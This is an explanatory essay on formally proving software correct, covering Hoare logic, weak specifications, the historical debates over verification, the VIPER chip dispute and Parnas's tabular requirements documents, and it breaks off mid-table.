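# Formal specification and proof of software: why it costs so much and where it has worked

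## How a program is proved correct

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer program does what it should. It requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, but not how. A program counts as verified when someone has proved, and a machine has checked, that it meets its specification under stated assumptions. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tried, such a proof covers every input.

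The idea of proving a program correct is nearly as old as the stored-program computer, and most of the basic theory existed by 1975. Almost no software in use today has been proved correct. The exceptions, which include a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, took specialists years. A proof about a four-line program already shows much of what makes the method attractive and a good part of what makes it expensive.

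### From Turing's assertions to Hoare's rules

In June 1949 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk at Cambridge on how to check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". He began with an analogy (reproduced in Leroy, 2021, *How can we reason about software?*). Someone who checks that 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768 add up to 26104 has to do it at one sitting, because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, the checker can take the columns separately and finish with one small addition. Turing proposed that the programmer of a long routine should likewise write down definite assertions about the state of the machine at chosen points, so that a checker could take it in parts. His example computed the factorial of n using only additions. To show that the machine does stop, he also wanted a quantity that decreases at every step and reaches zero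 when the machine stops.

According to Leroy, the American computer scientist Robert Floyd rediscovered the idea eighteen years later and made it formal. Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) attached a logical statement to each arrow of a flowchart. Each box then has a proof obligation, a claim that must be proved: if the statement on the incoming arrow holds when control arrives, the statement on the outgoing arrow holds when control leaves. Once all the obligations are proved, induction on the number of steps shows that if the opening statement is true when the program starts, the closing statement is true when it ends.

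Flowcharts are awkward for large programs. Tony Hoare, then at Belfast, moved the method to ordinary program text. His paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced what is now called the Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q} in modern notation. Here C is a piece of program, P is its precondition (what must hold before C runs) and Q is its postcondition (what must hold afterwards). The triple is true if every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P either never ends or ends in a state satisfying Q.

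A handful of rules generate true triples from the text of a program:

```
assignment    {Q[v := e]}  v := e  {Q}
sequence      from {P} C1 {R} and {R} C2 {Q}
              infer {P} C1; C2 {Q}
loop          from {I and B} C {I}
              infer {I} while B do C {I and not B}
consequence   from {P} C {Q}, where P' implies P and Q implies Q',
              infer {P'} C {Q'}
```

In the assignment rule, Q[v := e] means Q with every occurrence of the variable v replaced by the expression e. The rule works because whatever must be true of v after the assignment must be true of e before it. For example, for r ≥ 0 to hold after r := r − y, r − y ≥ 0 must hold beforehand. In the loop rule, I is the invariant, a statement that holds each time the computer tests the loop's condition B. If one pass through the body preserves I, any number of passes will, and when the loop ends, B must be false.

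### Seventeen divided by five

Hoare's worked example, and Floyd's before him, was division by repeated subtraction. The program finds the quotient q and the remainder r of x divided by y, for whole numbers:

```
q := 0;
r := x;
while r ≥ y do
    r := r − y; q := q + 1
```

The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which uniquely determines the quotient and remainder. Proving that the program meets this postcondition therefore proves functional correctness, meaning that the program does everything its specification requires. Proving only that r never goes negative would establish one narrow property.

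The invariant is x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. With x = 17 and y = 5 the states at successive tests of the loop condition are these:

| q | r | q·5 + r | r ≥ 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 1 | 12 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 17 | no |

The third column is the same in every row. Its value does change briefly inside the loop body. After the first subtraction and before q goes up, it is only 0·5 + 12 = 12. This is allowed because an invariant has to hold only at the loop test. The table shows the invariant for one pair of numbers, but the proof has to establish it for all pairs, which means meeting four obligations.

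- On entry, with q = 0 and r = x, the invariant reads x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0. The equation is arithmetic and the inequality is part of the precondition.
- Each pass must preserve the invariant. Working backwards with the assignment rule, through q := q + 1 and then through r := r − y, turns the invariant into x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0. The extra y cancels, which leaves x = q·y + r and r ≥ y. The first part is the old invariant and the second is the loop condition, so both are available.
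- On exit the invariant still holds and the loop condition is false, so r < y. Together these are the postcondition.
- The loop must end. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1, and r never drops below 0, so there can be at most x passes. A decreasing quantity of this sort is known as a variant.

Hoare set out his proof in twelve numbered lines and called it "excessively tedious". He also left out the last obligation, termination, and said so. His rules establish only partial correctness, which means that the result is correct if the program terminates. His theorem about division has no precondition, so it covers y = 0. With x = 17 and y = 0, the loop subtracts 0 from 17 for ever, but the theorem remains true because it concerns only runs that end. *Theory of Programs* (2015), a textbook-style treatment, points out that a loop that yields no result would satisfy its corresponding theorem.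 Floyd had required a positive divisor and proved termination for the same algorithm. His proof used a measure built from pairs of numbers, which Filliâtre calls unnecessarily complex in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)*.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra closed this gap in the definitions. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), he defined the weakest precondition wp(C, Q), which holds in exactly those starting states from which C is certain to terminate with Q true. For an assignment, wp is the same substitution as in Hoare's rule. For a sequence, wp(C1; C2, Q) = wp(C1, wp(C2, Q)), which is the backward calculation in the second obligation above. Code without loops can therefore be proved correct without ingenuity, by computing the weakest precondition and checking that the stated precondition implies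 it.

Loops are harder to prove correct. Dijkstra gave a formula for them, based on there being some number of passes after which the loop has finished properly, but Meyer (2025), in *The nature of loops in programming*, judges it useless for practical verification. In practice the prover has to find an invariant and a variant, which are two separate arguments, and Dijkstra wrote that finding them seems to require "invention".

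### Passing with the wrong program

Suppose that whoever wrote the specification forgot the clause r < y. The postcondition is now x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0, and the following program meets it:

```
q := 0;
r := x
```

Given 17 and 5, the program reports a quotient of 0 and a remainder of 17. The proof takes one line. The weakest precondition of the two assignments is x = 0·y + x and x ≥ 0, which the stated precondition implies. This proof is valid, and any correct proof checker will accept it. If the missing clause is restored, the same calculation adds the condition x < y, and the proof fails because 17 and 5 don't satisfy it.

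A specification is weak if a wrong or useless program can satisfy it. Even the full postcondition is weak in this sense, because it does not forbid the program to change x. A program that sets x, q and r all to 0 makes x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y true for every positive y without dividing anything. Dijkstra guards against this by stating his problems "for fixed x and y". Most readers assume that condition without noticing, so they tend not to notice when it is missing.

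A proof can succeed against a weak specification even when the program is wrong. Unlike a failed proof, it gives no sign of trouble, because the specification is the only formal statement of what the user wanted. To find the weakness, someone has to compare the specification with the user's intention, or check whether it rejects some programs known to be wrong.

### Why people had to supply the invariants

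No algorithm can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. The reason goes back to Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, and is best known today as the halting problem.

Suppose an algorithm H could correctly report whether any program stops on any input. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D loops forever if H reports that the program stops, and stops if H reports that it does not. When D is given its own text, it therefore loops if H reports that D stops, and stops if H reports that D loops. H is wrong in both cases, so no such H exists.

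No algorithm can decide every Hoare triple, even when the specification leaves out termination. The triple {true} C {false} is true exactly when C never ends, because no state satisfies "false". An algorithm that could decide every triple would therefore decide the halting problem.

This result rules out a single procedure that settles all programs, but it leaves open a proof about any particular program. Floyd thought that most correct programs do admit a proof of termination. Checking a finished proof also remains mechanical, since each line either fits the pattern of a rule or does not. The part of the work that resisted automation was finding the invariants. Floyd suggested in 1967 that a programmer might label the entrances of a flowchart and one arrow in each innermost loop, and leave a machine to fill in the other statements and try to prove them. A marginal note on a copy of his paper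 at UNSW in Sydney adds the condition "provided we know the invariants already".

Finding invariants is harder than the division example suggests. An invariant must be weak enough to hold at the first test and remain true after every pass, yet strong enough to give the postcondition when the loop ends. For example, r ≥ 0 is an invariant of the division loop, but it is useless alone because it leaves q unconstrained. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, single out the discovery of x = r + y·q as the step on which Hoare's proof depends. For binary search, which looks for a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving an interval, Meyer gives the invariant that the value is in the array if and only if it is in the current interval. A programmer can write the search many times without ever formulating this short invariant. *Loop invariants* (2012), which works through invariants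 for algorithms from many fields, concedes that programmers have some justification for finding them hard to devise, and reports that tools could not yet suggest them routinely.

### What the tools automate

Three families of tools developed around this division of labour. In a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, a person writes most of the proof and the machine automatically checks every step. These systems can also search for short stretches of the argument. In exchange for the manual work, the user can state and prove almost anything that mathematics can express. Large projects often use this freedom to prove refinement, which means that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of the detailed program.

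An automatic solver decides logical formulas without human guidance. The common kind is the SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which combines propositional logic with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories. It can prove obligations such as the four above in well under a second, or find values that refute them, though it may fail to reach an answer on harder formulas. It does not normally find the invariant. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* shows how this usually works in Why3, a tool that turns annotated programs into proof obligations and passes them to solvers. To prove the division program, a person adds four short annotations: a precondition, a postcondition, an invariant and a variant.

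Model checking doesn't need an invariant either. A model checker searches all the reachable states of a system for one that violates the stated property, and if it finds one, it can print the steps that led there. If x and y in the division program were restricted to numbers below 16, a simple checker could go through every starting pair and every state that follows. The result would hold only for those numbers, and the number of states grows very fast with the size of the system.

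### What the proof takes for granted

Every proof of this kind depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but was not itself proved. Turing's talk already contains an example. His factorial routine is correct provided that the result is less than 2 to the power 40, the capacity of a storage location, and he remarks that he has ignored this condition. The result exceeds this limit from n = 15 onwards.

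Hoare was more careful about arithmetic. He chose nine axioms for non-negative integers that remain true whether a machine halts on overflow, stays at its largest number or wraps round to zero, so his division proof holds in all three cases. But he still assumed that evaluating an expression changes nothing else in the machine, and he stated that the proof is useful only if the implementation of the language satisfies the axioms. The trusted base therefore includes the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, and the hardware that executes them, unless someone proves those correct as well. It also includes the specification, for the reason the two-line division program illustrates, and the program that checked the proof.

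Testing and proof catch different problems. Suppose a programmer writes r > y instead of r ≥ y in the loop condition. The faulty program still divides 17 by 5 correctly, passing through the same four states, and it works whenever y does not divide x. Given 15 and 5, it stops too early and returns a quotient of 2 with a remainder of 5. A tester finds the mistake only by trying a pair like this. Anyone attempting the proof will find it, because the loop now guarantees only r ≤ y on exit and the postcondition requires r < y. But a test runs the compiled program on a real machine, so it can expose a bad compiler, a faulty chip or an answer the user never wanted, none of which the proof covers.

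Hoare estimated that testing often took more than half the time of a programming project. He expected the rising cost of errors to make proof worthwhile eventually, but not soon. He wrote that program proving would be difficult "even for programmers of high caliber" and might apply only to quite simple designs.

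## Early objections to program proof, 1976 to 1991

By the mid-1970s, textbooks and journals were printing programs with proofs of their correctness, and some of these programs were wrong. These errors were embarrassing, but they were the easiest objection to answer. Over the next fifteen years, critics argued that nobody would read the proofs and that a proof could not cover a physical machine. A prominent software engineer also argued that nobody could specify, let alone prove correct, the most ambitious software system then under discussion.

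### Errors in published proofs

Susan Gerhart of Duke University and Lawrence Yelowitz of the University of Pittsburgh collected thirteen doubtful examples from the literature on mathematical methods of programming. They came across the examples in their ordinary reading. Four of the programs had come with some kind of proof. Their paper on the examples is the appendix to Gerhart (1976), *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*.

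One of the four appeared in an early description of the programming language Alphard. It was a version of the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes by repeatedly taking the smallest number left in a set, recording it as prime and striking out its multiples. The routine that should have returned the smallest number returned its position in the set instead. The number 2 was at position 0, so the program tried to strike out its multiples by counting up in steps of 0 and never finished. The published proof covered how the machine stores the set but not whether the routine returns the smallest number. Working through the first pass by hand was enough to expose the fault.

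Another program broke a text into lines. Its proof showed that each word the program printed was printed correctly, but not that the program printed every word, and the last one could remain in the buffer. A third example came from a textbook section meant to persuade readers that careful reasoning is a better guide to correctness than extensive testing. It searched a table of N entries with a loop that runs while I ≤ N and entry I differs from the key. If the key is absent, I reaches N + 1, which makes the first condition false, so logically the second no longer matters. But most compilers for the language, PL/I, produced code that evaluated the second condition anyway and so read past the end of the table, an error that a single test with a missing key would have revealed.

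Much of the trouble came from specifications that were weak in the same way as the careless one for division. Several authors had specified sorting by requiring only that the final array be in order, which a program can satisfy by filling the array with zeros. Gerhart had made a similar mistake in her thesis, where she proved a program for magic squares, grids whose rows, columns and main diagonals all have the same sum. She forgot to require that an N-by-N grid contain the whole numbers from 1 to N². She and Yelowitz repeat a story about a professor who set a class the same incomplete problem and had to admit that a student's grid of zeros met the requirements.

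A mechanical proof checker would have rejected the argument about the sieve, because nobody had proved the missing step. It would not have caught the problem with the zeros, which lay in the specification. Another faulty specification, for a program that tests whether a number is prime, came from a demonstration of a mechanical verifier. It required one thing if the answer J was 0 and another if J was 1, so the one-line program J := 2 satisfies it. Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed that the proof of the original program never used its precondition. They thought a person proving the program by hand would probably see this as a warning, but someone who merely ran the verifier might miss it.

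They still saw value in proof, and attributed most of the errors in the proved programs to failures to define what needed proving. They recommended that, before trusting a specification, programmers look for the shortest absurd program that meets it. They also advised testing programs as well as proving them, because the two methods have different weaknesses. This advice applies equally to machine-checked proofs.

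### Will anyone read the proofs?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, asked how mathematics survives mathematicians' mistakes. Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists had announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's proof.

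"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that a proof is a message. A mathematician first explains it to a colleague at a blackboard. If the argument holds up, it goes into a draft, then to referees, then to readers who restate it, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. Confidence in the theorem grows at each stage. Mathematicians rarely write out the full chain of formal logic that in principle lies behind the proof.

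They argued that a program proof goes through none of this. It is long but shallow, a chain of substitutions and simple algebra with no idea anyone would want to pass on. "Nobody is ever going to read it," they wrote. They concluded that program verification was bound to fail, because a proof needs readers to be believed.

De Millo and his co-authors thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question, but they also considered what would happen if one existed. A programmer would feed in 300 lines of code and get back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". He would know that the program was formally correct, but not within what limits it would work or what would happen beyond them. He might also stop guarding against failure. Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, reminded them of the *Titanic* because its designers had made no special provision for handling run-time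 errors, on the grounds that verified programs should not have any.

Defenders of verification hoped to prove small algorithms first and combine the proofs later. De Millo and colleagues replied that production software isn't made of small algorithms. By one estimate, more than half the code consisted of user interfaces and error messages. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Because such specifications change daily and altering a single line can wreck a program, De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof would carry over from one version to the next.

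The journal printed eleven letters in reply. Most of the writers were pleased, including Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, now understood why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. Two correspondents defended verification. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University pointed out that nobody reads compiled machine code either. People had once resisted compilers for much the same reasons, then learned to trust them. Maurer also argued that an unaltered subroutine keeps its precondition and postcondition, so its proof still holds when other parts of the program change. A program with n subroutines therefore needs n + 1 separate proofs, and a small change to the program should require only a somewhat larger change to the proof. He offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about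 $10,000, but admitted that this was not cost-effective.

The other defender, Leslie Lamport of SRI International, wrote a *Letter to the Editor* (1979) comparing an unproved program to a conjecture. He had noticed that the issue containing the attack on verification also set out the publisher's rules for submitting programs, which covered indentation and comments but did not require any demonstration that the program was correct. In a later note on the letter, Lamport granted that De Millo and his co-authors had made some excellent observations. He complained that they had framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without verification and a view of verification held only by its most naive proponents, though he conceded that there were quite a few of those.

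De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were not persuaded. Maurer had described solving a puzzle about an eleven-line sorting program while driving home, and turning back to tell a colleague. They took this as evidence for their own side. People talk about sorting because it is interesting, they said, but would he have turned back over a report writer in a Cobol accounts package? They added that if proof no longer promised perfection, its advocates had to show that it was at least as effective as ordinary testing, and that there was no objective evidence of this.

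Maurer's comparison with compilers has held up well. The C compiler and the operating-system kernel mentioned earlier disproved the prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED" for a real system. A machine can check a proof that nobody wants to read, and the core of a proof checker can be small enough for people to read even when the proofs are too long.

But readers still have to examine the theorem. Another correspondent, Joshua Turner, observed that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, perhaps as long as the one under test and open to the same mistakes. If the specification runs to volumes, reading it brings the same boredom that De Millo and his co-authors described. An unread proof also doesn't give anyone the understanding that mathematicians get from reading each other's work, and this loss matters more when AI writes proofs too long for any person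 to follow. Maurer's answer about changes works only if a change to one part doesn't alter the specifications of the others.

### The program and the machine

James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota in Duluth, thought that De Millo and his co-authors had made the wrong objection to verification. Whether people read a proof affects how many believe it, but not whether it is valid. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that even a valid proof is about the wrong object.

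Fetzer's argument depends on two meanings of "program". In the first, a program is an abstract structure, a text interpreted by rules that people have laid down. Its behaviour follows from those rules, so it can be proved. In the second, a program is something that makes a physical machine do things. Whether electrical events in the machine follow the rules is a causal question that only observation can answer. Similarly, a surveyor can prove that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees, but has to measure to find out whether three posts in a field form such a triangle. Fetzer concluded that program verification could not, even in theory, give a completely reliable guarantee of how a running program will perform.

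Binary search gives an example of the gap. On each pass the program looks at the midpoint of the current interval, (low + high)/2. A proof of correctness relies on the midpoint lying between low and high. For mathematical integers it always does. Many programs, however, store integers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. Take low = 1.2 billion and high = 1.3 billion:

| | mathematical integers | 32-bit integers |
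|---|---|---|
| low + high | 2,500,000,000 | −1,794,967,296 |
| (low + high)/2 | 1,250,000,000 | −897,483,648 |

The true sum does not fit, so the machine wraps it round, in effect subtracting 2³² (4,294,967,296). The program then tries to look up an array element with a negative index. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the binary search in Java's standard library, reported that his version had contained this fault for about nine years. He had learned the algorithm's pitfalls from Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls*, and Bentley's version, which came with a proof and tests, had the same fault. The fault appears only with enormous arrays, which few people had at the time.

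This example supports Fetzer only in part. Bentley's proof assumed the wrong arithmetic, but a prover can use the right one. With 32-bit integers, the prover must also show that low + high never exceeds 2,147,483,647, and the failed attempt shows where the fault is. Writing the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2 fixes it, because no step produces a number larger than high, which already fits in 32 bits. Nine years before Fetzer's article, Maurer had written that a proof that ignores the machine's word size is incomplete and needs a second proof about the compiled program in its actual machine environment.

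So a defender of verification can keep extending the model downwards, from the program text to the compiled code and then to the logic of the processor. Many of Fetzer's critics thought they were already doing roughly this. In 1989, ten researchers, including Gerhart, wrote to the journal to protest its decision to publish him and accused him of misrepresenting the aims of their field.

Fetzer is right that, however detailed the model, somebody has to assume that the physical chip behaves like it, and a manufacturing defect can make that assumption false. But every engineering calculation depends on a similar assumption, and engineers still work out the stresses in a bridge even though the steel might contain a flaw. His argument rules out certainty, but a proof can still exclude a great many faults. Philosophy can't determine how many it excludes in practice, a question De Millo and his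 co-authors had already raised in 1979.

### Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, depended on software to detect missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them. David Parnas, who had spent years on software for Navy aircraft, joined the panel that advised the programme's office on computing for battle management. He resigned on 28 June 1985. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had reached his conclusions after attending the panel's first meeting and thinking the problem over, and that he did not object to weapons development in general. The eight essays he submitted with his resignation appeared as Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

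He began by explaining why all software is unreliable. Traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous behaviour, where a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can rule out surprises by keeping components within their normal range. Digital devices don't behave continuously, but the early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has enormously many states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, each of which engineers can test exhaustively. Software has even more states and very little repetition. The binary search shows how a small change in input can cause a failure. The midpoint is right when low + high is 2,147,483,647, but the result is negative when the sum is one larger.

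De Millo and his co-authors had also noticed that programs are discontinuous, and had called this the death knell for verification. Discontinuity is a better argument against testing, because testers have to assume that the untried cases resemble the tried ones, and a proof does not depend on that assumption. Parnas acknowledged that many researchers expected logic to do for software what continuous mathematics does for bridges. He thought they had not yet shown this in practice, because the formulas describing a program were often harder to understand than the program itself.

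Programmers of a missile defence system would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of an attack. Nobody could predict which sensors, weapons and communication channels would still work once the attack began, or how much computation the battle would require. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand either. Parnas knew of no large software system that had gone into service without such tests. Even after testing, military software needed repairs in the field, and a war lasting minutes would leave no time for them. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter to make repairs, and Parnas had heard of debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

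Parnas devoted an essay to whether this software could be proved correct. The proved programs he had seen were well under 500 lines long and performed neat mathematical tasks. The proof techniques then available coped poorly with several processes sharing memory. In twenty years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it rested on extremely unrealistic assumptions. But this software had to keep working while the enemy destroyed parts of the system. A proof of any part of it would also be long, complicated and read only by its author, and he considered such proofs unreliable.

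The underlying problem was the lack of a specification, without which a proof would have no meaning. Even if somebody wrote one, nobody could prove that a program satisfying it would do what people wanted when the battle came. Parnas held that engineers learn what to require by building and using similar systems, and nobody had fought this kind of battle before. He still valued precision and favoured using mathematics to document software, though he would criticise formal methods again in 2010.

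The limits he described on program size and concurrency were those of the techniques of 1985, and later work extended them. Maurer's answer applies to his worry about unread proofs. Better provers don't solve the problem of the missing specification, because they can't supply information about an enemy's decoys, and a proof based on guesses about the decoys is reliable only to the extent that the guesses are right.

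Some of his opponents thought he had claimed too much. In July 1985 the computer scientist John McCarthy drafted a reply, *Computing for SDI*, objecting that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, and it answers anyone who says such proofs are impossible in principle, but it does not address the absence of a specification.

The panel that Parnas had left gave the more substantial answer in December 1985, when it reported as the Eastport Study Group. It accepted much of his criticism. The group faulted the defence contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and leaving the software until later, and it agreed that a tightly coordinated, centrally controlled system would need software nobody could trust. But it blamed the design, and argued that the software for each battle station would be simpler if the stations worked largely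 on their own and exchanged little information. Engineers could test one station or a small group and infer how the whole system would perform, and the remaining stations could keep working if some were lost. Such a system would be less efficient, since two stations might fire at the same target, for example, but the group thought the benefits justified this. Charles Seitz, one of its members, argued against Parnas in a public debate that year, and Bowyer (2002) later built teaching material on safety-critical software around their presentations.

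Decentralisation answers part of the case. It reduces the ways components can interfere with each other, and Parnas had said that the human mind could not fully grasp such interactions. But every station would still share the same uncertainty about the enemy. It is also hard to infer how the whole system would behave from how its parts behave. Parnas had seen software survive component failures only where, among other conditions, the failures were statistically independent. Stations running copies of the same program would share its faults, so one unforeseen decoy might defeat them all at once. The United States never built the system, so the dispute was never tested in practice.

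### What "proved" meant for VIPER

Parnas and his opponents agreed on what a proof would be, but the makers and sellers of VIPER, a British microprocessor, did not, and their disagreement ended in a lawsuit. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed VIPER in the 1980s for safety-critical uses. The designers described the chip at several levels of detail. The top level specified what each instruction does to the registers and memory, and lower levels added the machine's internal steps, then its main functional blocks and finally its logic gates. A full proof would have to connect each level to the one below it.

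Avra Cohn at Cambridge used HOL, a proof assistant, to prove the first of these connections and part of the second, down to the functional blocks. For the step from there to the gates, the designers relied on a systematic form of simulation. This was careful engineering by the standards of the time, but it was not a formal proof from top to bottom. The chip's design was nevertheless publicized as proved correct.

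Cohn objected to such language in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989). She pointed out that a proof relates one formal description to another, and that neither the physical chip nor its designers' intentions are formal descriptions. Her warning about the chip is the same as Fetzer's argument, but she had done the proofs herself. In 1990 Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt, of the Texas firm Computational Logic, reviewed the work for NASA and found that the chain of formal proof was incomplete.

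Charter Technologies, a small company with rights to sell VIPER, sued the Ministry in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misled it. The Ministry contested this. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court had to decide what counts as a proof.

A logician would have taken the word "proof" to mean a complete chain of inferences in a formal system. The designers could point to a mixture of formal proof and exhaustive checking that gave them more confidence in the processor than they would have had in an ordinary chip. A customer might reasonably have taken the word as a promise that the processor would not go wrong, which no proof could have supported. In the same year as the lawsuit, the Ministry issued Defence Standard 00-55, an interim standard for safety-critical software that defined "formal proof" separately from the less demanding "rigorous argument".

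## Parnas's alternative: precise documentation

By the time Parnas left the missile-defence panel in 1985, he had spent years on a more modest use of mathematics than proof. He wanted programmers to write down exactly what a product must do before they built it, and to have people who know the subject check the document, as other engineers do. A proof might follow, but the document would be useful even without one, because designers, testers and maintenance programmers could all consult it.

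*Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) sets out the mature version of this view. Engineers can calculate pressures and load factors from conventional engineering documents, but the documents that programmers write before the code are mostly narratives about the system's role, scenarios of its use or "glowing descriptions" of its attractions, which nobody can use to evaluate a design. Faults therefore come to light when the program is nearly finished and corrections cost most. Parnas and Madey proposed to define each standard document by the mathematical relations it must describe. They left the notation open because they thought papers on formal methods had been precise about syntax but had neglected what to write down.

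### The A-7E requirements document

The approach grew out of work on the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft whose onboard program handled navigation and weapons delivery. In November 1978 Heninger, Kallander, Parnas and Shore, working for the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, issued a 523-page requirements document for the existing program.

The core of the document was a set of tables, each giving the value of one output in terms of conditions outside the computer. The team worked from the outputs because, as Parnas and Clements remark in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), nobody will mind if the program never reads its inputs as long as its outputs are right. For each output, the document also gave the required accuracy and how often the program had to recompute it. Other sections covered likely changes and what the program should do when it could not meet its full requirements, a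 decision most requirements documents left to the programmer.

Pilots reviewed the tables and, according to Atlee in *Parnas Tables*, found hundreds of errors of detail. They had no training in logic, but they read a formal specification closely enough to correct it, and had good reason to, since it described an aircraft they flew. Their review contrasts with the prediction De Millo and his co-authors made soon afterward, that nobody would read program proofs.

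The document also stayed in use after the project ended. Parnas and Clements report that testers used it years later to choose their tests, and that engineers planning a change used it to describe what could and could not be altered. They were describing their own work, but there is independent evidence of the document's value from the Air Force. The software manager for the A-7D, a sister aircraft, had his team adapt the document and keep it up to date.

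### Faking a rational process

Parnas had argued in 1985 that engineers learn what to require by building similar systems. That makes it hard to finish a requirements document before starting the design, as Parnas and Clements accepted in their 1986 paper, subtitled *How and Why to Fake It*. Customers rarely know exactly what they want, facts that upset the design turn up during coding, and requirements change for outside reasons. Programmers also bring pet ideas to the project or have to reuse old software to stay within budget. Parnas and Clements doubted that anyone had ever derived a real system step by step from its requirements. They said that even the small derivations in textbooks show the process the author wishes he had followed.

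Parnas and Clements advised writing the documents that a rational process would have produced. If a fact is missing, the writer notes the gap where the fact belongs, and the team designs as though that fact were likely to change. If a decision turns out badly, the team rewrites every affected document as if the new decision had been the original one. The team also records the alternatives it rejected, with reasons, for anyone who wonders about them years later. They compared this to mathematicians publishing a polished proof instead of the tortuous one they found first.

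One of these documents divides the program into modules by information hiding, a principle Parnas published in 1972. Each module hides one design decision that is likely to change. If only one module contains the details of a particular pressure sensor, then replacing the sensor means rewriting only that module. Other programmers see only the module's interface specification, which contains just enough information to use the module. Maurer's 1979 defence of verification relied on the assumption that a program's parts keep their specifications when one of them changes, and information hiding is a way to design programs so that this is usually true.

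Before anyone codes a module, its designer can check the design on paper. Parnas and Madey ask for three things: a description of the module's data, a function that translates the stored data into what an outside user sees, and a description of what each routine does to the data. They express the outside view as a sequence of events, but a set makes a simpler example. Suppose a module offers its users a set of active alarms and stores them in a list. Adding alarm 7 to the list [3, 7] gives [3, 7, 7], which still represents the set {3, 7}, so the routine for adding is correct. If the routine for removing an alarm deletes only the first 7 it finds, the list becomes [3, 7] again, and the user sees {3, 7} instead of {3}. In this small-scale form of refinement, running any routine and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then making the change that the interface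 specification describes.

### A table with three rows

Suppose a safety system must send a trip signal, which orders a shutdown, when a reading gets too high. The signal is off at readings of 100 or below and on at readings of 110 or above. Between those values it keeps its last state, so a reading that hovers around either threshold does not switch it on and off repeatedly.

| Condition | Trip signal |
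|---|---|
| reading ≤ 100 | off |
| 100 < reading < 110 | no change |
| reading ≥ 110 | on |

Wassyng and Lawford (2003), in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*, insist that the conditions in tables of this form be disjoint, so that no two are true at once, and complete, so that at least one is always true. The conditions here are both disjoint and complete, because every reading is in exactly one of the three ranges they describe, which are 100 or less, above 100 but below 110, and 110 or more.

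Now suppose the author writes "reading < 100" in the first row. The conditions are still disjoint, but a reading of exactly 100 satisfies none of them. Two programmers could fill the gap differently without noticing that it was there. One tests for the "on" case first, then for readings above 100, and switches the signal off in all remaining cases. The other tests for "off" and "on" and otherwise leaves the signal alone. Both programs agree with every row of the faulty table, but they behave differently:

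| Reading | 98 | 111 | 100 | 104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | off | on | off | off |
| Second program | off | on | on | on |

The difference persists at 104 because the signal keeps its last value there. A reviewer can find the gap without knowing about reactors, and an automatic solver can find it by searching for a reading that makes all three conditions false. Even the corrected table does not define the signal if the first reading after the computer starts is 105, because there is no last value to keep. Somebody has to specify an initial value.

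A formula could express the same requirement, and for three cases it would be just as clear. Parnas and Madey preferred tables because the functions that programs compute jump from one value to another at many points, and the conditional expressions that describe them are long and hard to read. In Atlee's example, the formula for a lift's direction takes several lines of nested conditions. The equivalent table has four cells, which cover whether anyone is waiting at or above the current floor and whether anyone is waiting at or below it.

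### Four kinds of variable

The trip table refers to a reading, but safety depends on the actual pressure or power and on whether the reactor shuts down. Parnas and Madey therefore distinguish four groups of quantities. The monitored quantities, m, are those in the world that the system should measure, such as the true pressure. The inputs, i, are the numbers in the computer's input registers, and the outputs, o, are the contents of its output registers. The controlled quantities, c, are those in the world that the system should influence. Each letter stands for the history of its values over time, as in control engineering, so a requirement can include a deadline without any special logic for time.

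Five relations connect them:

| Relation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| NAT(m, c) | what nature and existing equipment allow |
| IN(m, i) | what the sensors may report for given true values |
| SOF(i, o) | what the software may output for given inputs |
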